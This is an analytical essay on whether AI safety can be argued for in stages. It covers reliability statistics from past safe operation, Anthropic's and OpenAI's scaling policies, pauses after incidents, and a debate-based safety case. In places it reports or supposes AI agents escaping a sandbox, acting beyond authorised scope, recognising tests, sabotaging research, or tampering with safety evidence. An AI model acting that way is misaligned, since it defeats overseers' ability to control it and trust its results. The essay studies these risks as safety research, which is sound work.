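Conitzer's theorem assumes that developers take small steps and stop when they get a warning. A simpler argument for building AI in stages is that the next system will be safe because the last one was safe and the step between them is small. This argument can be a deduction or a prediction from experience, and each needs different support.

### The claim as a deduction and as a prediction

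The claim is a valid deduction only if we add the premise that a small change to a system makes only a small difference to its safety. Suppose the present system has a 0.1% chance of causing a serious accident in a year, and its developer can show that each step adds at most 0.2 percentage points. The next system's chance is then at most 0.3%, but the bound rises with each step and reaches 4.1% after twenty. A developer who accepts a risk of up to 1% can use this argument for four steps but needs a different one for the fifth.

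The premise is often false for software. If a programmer changes ≤ to ≥ in the spending gate, the gate blocks small purchases and approves any charge that takes the total to 100 or more. Trained networks may change more smoothly, but developers usually measure a step by computing power or test scores, and a small rise in a score can mean a large rise in what a system can do. Suppose a cyberattack takes 100 consecutive actions and fails if any of them is wrong. A model that gets each action right 95% of the time succeeds in 0.6% of its attempts, while one that gets each action right 99% of the time succeeds in 37%.

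As a prediction, the claim relies on the record of earlier steps. Suppose a developer has taken ten steps, all safe. If each had a 26% chance of going wrong, ten safe steps would still happen 5% of the time. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, the record therefore can't exclude a risk of just under 26% for the next step. Even this estimate assumes that the steps are alike, but each may produce a system with abilities that none of its predecessors had. Tests of the new system can provide much better evidence, but a developer who uses them is no longer inferring its safety from that of the previous system.

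| | Formal model | Empirically validated model |
|---|---|---|
| What it establishes | Every run that the model allows has the proved property | A probability that the next cases will turn out like the observed ones |
| What it assumes | A sound verifier, a consistent theory, the right specification, and a deployed system that does nothing relevant outside the model | Future cases resemble past ones, and the system behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it |
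| What would refute it | An error in the proof, or a real event that the model excludes (the theorem is then still true, but about a different system) | Predictions that fail more often than chance allows, or one accident if the claim was that there would be none |
| How far it reaches beyond present systems | To any system that satisfies the premises, however capable | To systems and conditions similar to those observed |
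| How it fails | Without warning, when something happens that the model left out | Gradually as conditions drift, or suddenly when the system or its use changes |

A proof's scope depends on its premises. Unlike the proof about the spending gate, a proof that assumes an agent has particular goals applies to the next system only if someone can show that training gave that system the same goals.

### Confidence from past safe operation

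Companies often put a new machine into limited use, watch it for a while and then use it more widely. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, work out how much confidence this can justify, using self-driving vehicles as their example. Showing that these vehicles have fatal accidents no more often than human drivers would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, so Bishop et al. instead calculate the probability that a system will have no accident over a stated amount of future use.

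Suppose engineers are 90% sure that the self-driving trucks in a mine have no design fault that could cause an accident. The trucks then run for a year without one, and the engineers want to know how sure they can be about the next five years. That depends on how often faulty trucks would have accidents, which nobody knows, so Bishop and colleagues use the rate that gives the most pessimistic answer. If faulty trucks had accidents often, the first year would probably have exposed the fault. If they had accidents very rarely, the next five years would probably be safe anyway. The worst case lies in between, where faulty trucks have a 69% chance of getting through a year:

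- one safe year: 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.69 = 0.969
- six safe years: 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.69⁶ ≈ 0.911
- five more safe years after the first: 0.911/0.969 ≈ 0.94

The engineers can therefore be at least 94% sure, but only four percentage points of that come from the safe year. They could have been 90% sure of any number of safe years before the trucks ran, because trucks without a fault never have this kind of accident.

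Prior confidence matters more the further ahead the engineers look. To be 95% sure that the system will run without failure for a hundred times as long as the record, they must already have been about 95% sure that it had no fault. For a period one fifth as long as the record, 50% prior confidence is enough. This is a good argument for working in stages, since a developer with moderate confidence can begin with a small trial and extend it as the record grows.

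The method measures periods by amount of use rather than calendar time. If the mine adds trucks at a steady rate, a safe year supports the same confidence for about 17 more months instead of five years, because more trucks are running. Use of an AI model can grow much faster. Suppose a safe month-long trial covers a million tasks, which supports confidence in the next five million. If the developer then releases the model and it handles a million tasks a day, that confidence covers five days. If those days are also safe, the record of six million tasks supports confidence in another 30 million, or about a month of use.

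Bishop and colleagues think high prior confidence could be reasonable for a simple safety monitor on a closed site, such as one that brakes when an obstacle is too close, but not for a car on public roads that depends on machine learning. For such a car, they suppose a developer is 80% sure of at most one accident per 100 million kilometres. In early tests, this supports 90% confidence in the safety of about three times as much driving as has already been recorded, so if one test car completes a safe month, running three cars the next month is justified.

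A proof is one possible source of prior confidence. In an example from Strigini (2025), engineers have a proof that a mission fails with a probability of 10⁻⁷, but they are only 90% sure it is correct, and if it is wrong the probability is 10⁻². The risk is then about 10⁻³, and nearly all of it comes from doubt about the proof, as in Ord and colleagues' calculation. Strigini adds that safe operation under strict monitoring can reduce this doubt. After 500 missions without a failure, the risk falls to about 7 × 10⁻⁶. If nobody knows how often missions would fail when the proof is wrong, the worst case after 500 missions without a failure is about 8 × 10⁻⁵.

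Combining proof with evidence from operation has an advantage over proof alone, because a record of operating the machine can reduce doubt about whether the model fits it, which a proof checker can't do. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly wrong an assessment made before operation can be.

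In the mine example, one accident removes all the confidence, because it shows that the trucks had a fault. After the escape of July 2026, OpenAI could no longer have used this calculation to argue that its agents never leave their sandbox. It could have repaired the sandbox and started a new record.

The calculation also treats each trip as an independent trial. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines what happens when a tester is unsure of this. A very long run of clean tests can eventually reduce the confidence the tester can justify, because it may mean the tests were too similar, not that the software is reliable. This doesn't happen if the tester had some confidence from the start that the software had no faults.

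### Carrying a record over to a changed system

The calculation for the mine also requires the trucks and their use to stay the same. Bishop and colleagues think this is realistic for machines that do well-understood work in a controlled place, where engineers traditionally avoid changing anything critical. Consumer cars get frequent upgrades, so the calculation applies only to the short periods between them.

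The old record can still help if the developer can show that a change did not make the system less safe. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much the record helps when the car stays the same and the season changes. In the paper's example, difficult conditions make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so an assessor is 90% sure that the car is at least as safe in summer as in winter. The assessor is also 80% sure, for each season, that the car fails in at most one driving scenario in 10,000, and wants to show that it fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000.

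After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4% sure. Adding 1,000 safe winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%. About 120 extra summer scenarios would have the same effect, so each winter scenario counts for roughly an eighth as much as direct evidence. More winter driving would add less and less, because the assessor's initial beliefs limit how far it can raise confidence.

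In this framework, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system itself for future work. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) mentions earlier work on changed vehicles, which assumes that the change was an improvement.

A staged development claim has to establish this, because the safety of the last AI system is little evidence that the next one will be safe unless the developer already has good reason to think the next one is no worse. The assessor could compare weather and traffic in the car's two seasons, but nobody has a similar measure for a more capable AI. The new abilities that make it worth building also give it new ways to do harm. If an agent was safe partly because it could not find software bugs, a successor that can find them may not be safe.

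### How developers make staged claims

In several safety-critical industries, a company that wants to operate a dangerous system writes a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, including training, so a developer would also have to explain why a system is safe enough to build.

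Anthropic's policy used to resemble an induction with the rules for each step written in advance. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the company's public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic had also promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. It dropped that promise in March 2025, saying that dangerous abilities don't naturally come in discrete levels.

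Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this approach on 24 February, and the company had revised it four times by July. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold for each dangerous ability and recommends what a developer that reaches the threshold should be able to argue. For example, once AI systems have wide access to sensitive assets and could plausibly commit sabotage, a developer should make "a strong argument" that they won't do so in a way that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.

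Anthropic expects this threshold to matter first inside AI companies, where a model might manipulate how people train its successors, or the evidence they use to judge whether those successors are safe. At first, the argument for safety can depend mainly on what the model can't do. As models improve, a developer will probably need to add monitoring, restrictions on the models' access, and evidence that they have no tendency to deceive. Anthropic also warns that AI may eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments, and that analysts would then have to consider whether it had tampered with the evidence.

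The new policy better reflects how little anyone knows about future safeguards, but it is harder to enforce. An outsider could have compared a list of required controls with those in place. Deciding whether an argument is strong takes judgement, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may reach very different conclusions. It would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate, but for its own models, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They need approval from two oversight bodies if the case depends heavily on comparisons with the risks from competitors.

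Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It promises outside review when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits information readers need to assess the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the oversight bodies, can also request a review.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities into levels. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that this framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its safety rules because they were out of date.

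By then OpenAI had begun to justify training in stages. After the Hugging Face incident, it held back its largest planned training run while it used smaller runs and evaluations to gather evidence about alignment. In September it called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. It also introduced a compulsory alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra before wider internal use, and said it would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard.

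Holding back the large run is better than relying on the last system's record, because the smaller runs can reveal problems with the new methods. But going ahead still assumes that the results will carry over to the larger run. For example, if a model needs a certain level of ability to recognise a test, the models from the smaller runs may all fall below it.

### Whether the steps have been small

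To meet Conitzer's assumption about small steps, developers need to know roughly how far the next system is from the danger level.

Anthropic tried to build this knowledge into its first policy, with a sixfold buffer in scale between the models it tested and a dangerous threshold. After a year, it reported that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer. It could not use its techniques to predict confidently how a larger model would perform, so it had relied on observations and rough predictions. On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) says it considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but that numerical predictions might become necessary later. From October 2024, its policy required a full assessment after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms,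 or after six months of other improvements. This rule limits the time and computing power between assessments, but not the increase in ability.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how quickly ability can increase. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best AI score was 0.50% when the benchmark was released in March 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, using the foundation's standard software for connecting models to the puzzles.

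Developers did try a system between the two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16% on 24 July. Whether it could have given a warning depends on the scores at which warning signs appear and systems become dangerous. If warning signs appeared at 20% and danger at 50%, Opus 5 could have shown those signs. If the thresholds were 35% and 60%, Opus 5 would have scored too low to show them, and Astra would have been dangerous. These thresholds are only illustrative because ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure danger, and developers don't know the real ones.

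The intermediate system, Opus 5, also came from a different company, which released it 41 days before OpenAI released Astra. OpenAI had probably done much of the work on Astra by then, so it could hardly have waited for a full evaluation of Opus 5 before building something stronger. The theorem assumes a single group of developers that tries systems in order, but rival companies build them at the same time.

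A step can even happen without a new model. Astra scored 62.7% with one set of software and, on the same day, 99.9% with another that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context. A developer that evaluates each new model only once would miss this kind of increase.

Trying an intermediate system helps only if the evaluation detects the problems that matter. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model built for long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in new ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, designed new tests based on these failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. The case shows the value of staged use, since OpenAI found the failures while few people were using the model. It is also evidence against any claim that a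 new model is safe because it passes tests written for earlier ones.

### Whether anyone stopped

A pledge to stop could support the theorem's assumption that people heed the warning, and Anthropic's old policy came closest to such a pledge. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company had committed to pausing development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the policy's rewrite acknowledges that it had been easy to get the impression of Anthropic "binding ourselves to the mast", and accepts significant responsibility for the change.

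Under its present policy, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in only two circumstances. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such arguments, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if Anthropic is level with a careless competitor, although Anthropic says it would remain free to pause and would strongly consider doing so.

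Anthropic's reason is that if one careful developer stops and the others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. If that is right, the premise about stopping can't be established for one company at a time. A company that wants to stop also has to recognise the warning. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out and that the decision required more subjective judgement than it would like.

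OpenAI has not made a comparable pledge to stop in every case, but it has stopped some work. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised. This shows that a leading company will sometimes give up a release because of a safety test, even under strong commercial pressure.

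OpenAI's decision not to release the model falls short of what the theorem requires, because the model already existed. Its pauses in training come closer. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and its largest run for longer, but it restarted that run on 28 August. It had strengthened its isolation and monitoring, but Conitzer's proof covers only people who stop. Anyone who restarts needs a new argument that the next warning will also come in time.

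OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that the company will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", though he believes broader interventions are required. The record so far supports the prediction that companies will sometimes pause after a serious incident, but not the premise that all of them will stop every time.

### A safety case built on debate

Some safety arguments combine a theorem with premises that only experiments can support. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by producing false results. The developer trains the agent through debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a judge decides who is right. The aim is to make honesty the best way to win, even on questions that the judge couldn't answer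 alone.

In an invented example, an AI gives a total for a million invoices, and the judge has time to read only one. The AI must split the list in half and give a subtotal for each half. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must also be wrong, or the two won't add up to the total. The AI's opponent points to a half with a wrong subtotal, and the AI has to split that half in the same way. After 20 rounds only one invoice remains, and the judge can see that the AI has misstated it. If the total is right, an honest AI can defend every subtotal, and the opponent can never lead the judge to a misstated invoice.

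Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proved a much more general theorem in 2018. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited computing time can settle what mathematicians believe is a much larger class of problems than the judge could settle by checking a single argument.

Buhl and colleagues' safety case depends on four claims:

1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
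2. Good performance in the game implies that it is mostly honest.
3. It won't become much less honest while it is in use.
4. The setting in which it works can tolerate some errors.

The theorem supports the second claim, but only if the debaters play well enough and the judge is reliable. In the invoice example, suppose the opponent can tell that the total is wrong but not which half contains the mistake. If one entry is false and the opponent has to guess in each round, it has about a one in a million chance of finding that entry. A dishonest AI could then win nearly every debate. Research questions are also harder to divide than a list of invoices, and a judge may get even the last small step wrong.

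Experiments have to support the first claim, since a developer can measure how often the agent wins but can't prove that training has found the best strategy. Buhl and colleagues also require a guarantee that the agent explores enough strategies during training, because it can't learn to use one it never tries. Whether the fourth claim holds depends on the work the agent is given. If the agent completes 10,000 tasks and is dishonest in 1% of them, it is dishonest 100 times. That may be tolerable if sabotage would take many false results in a row, but not if one false result about a successor's safety could be enough.

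The third claim raises the problem of staged development again. Buhl and colleagues propose to keep the agent honest by continuing to train it while it works, so each update makes it a slightly different system. The calculation for the mine trucks doesn't apply, because it requires a record from a system that stays the same. The developer has to show that each update preserves honesty, or keep testing whether the agent is honest.

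An agent that argues honestly in short debates might behave differently over weeks of research, and its developer would have to watch it do that work to find out. OpenAI had a similar problem with its long-running model in July 2026, although not in a test of debate. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and people discovered the new failures only when they used it for long tasks.
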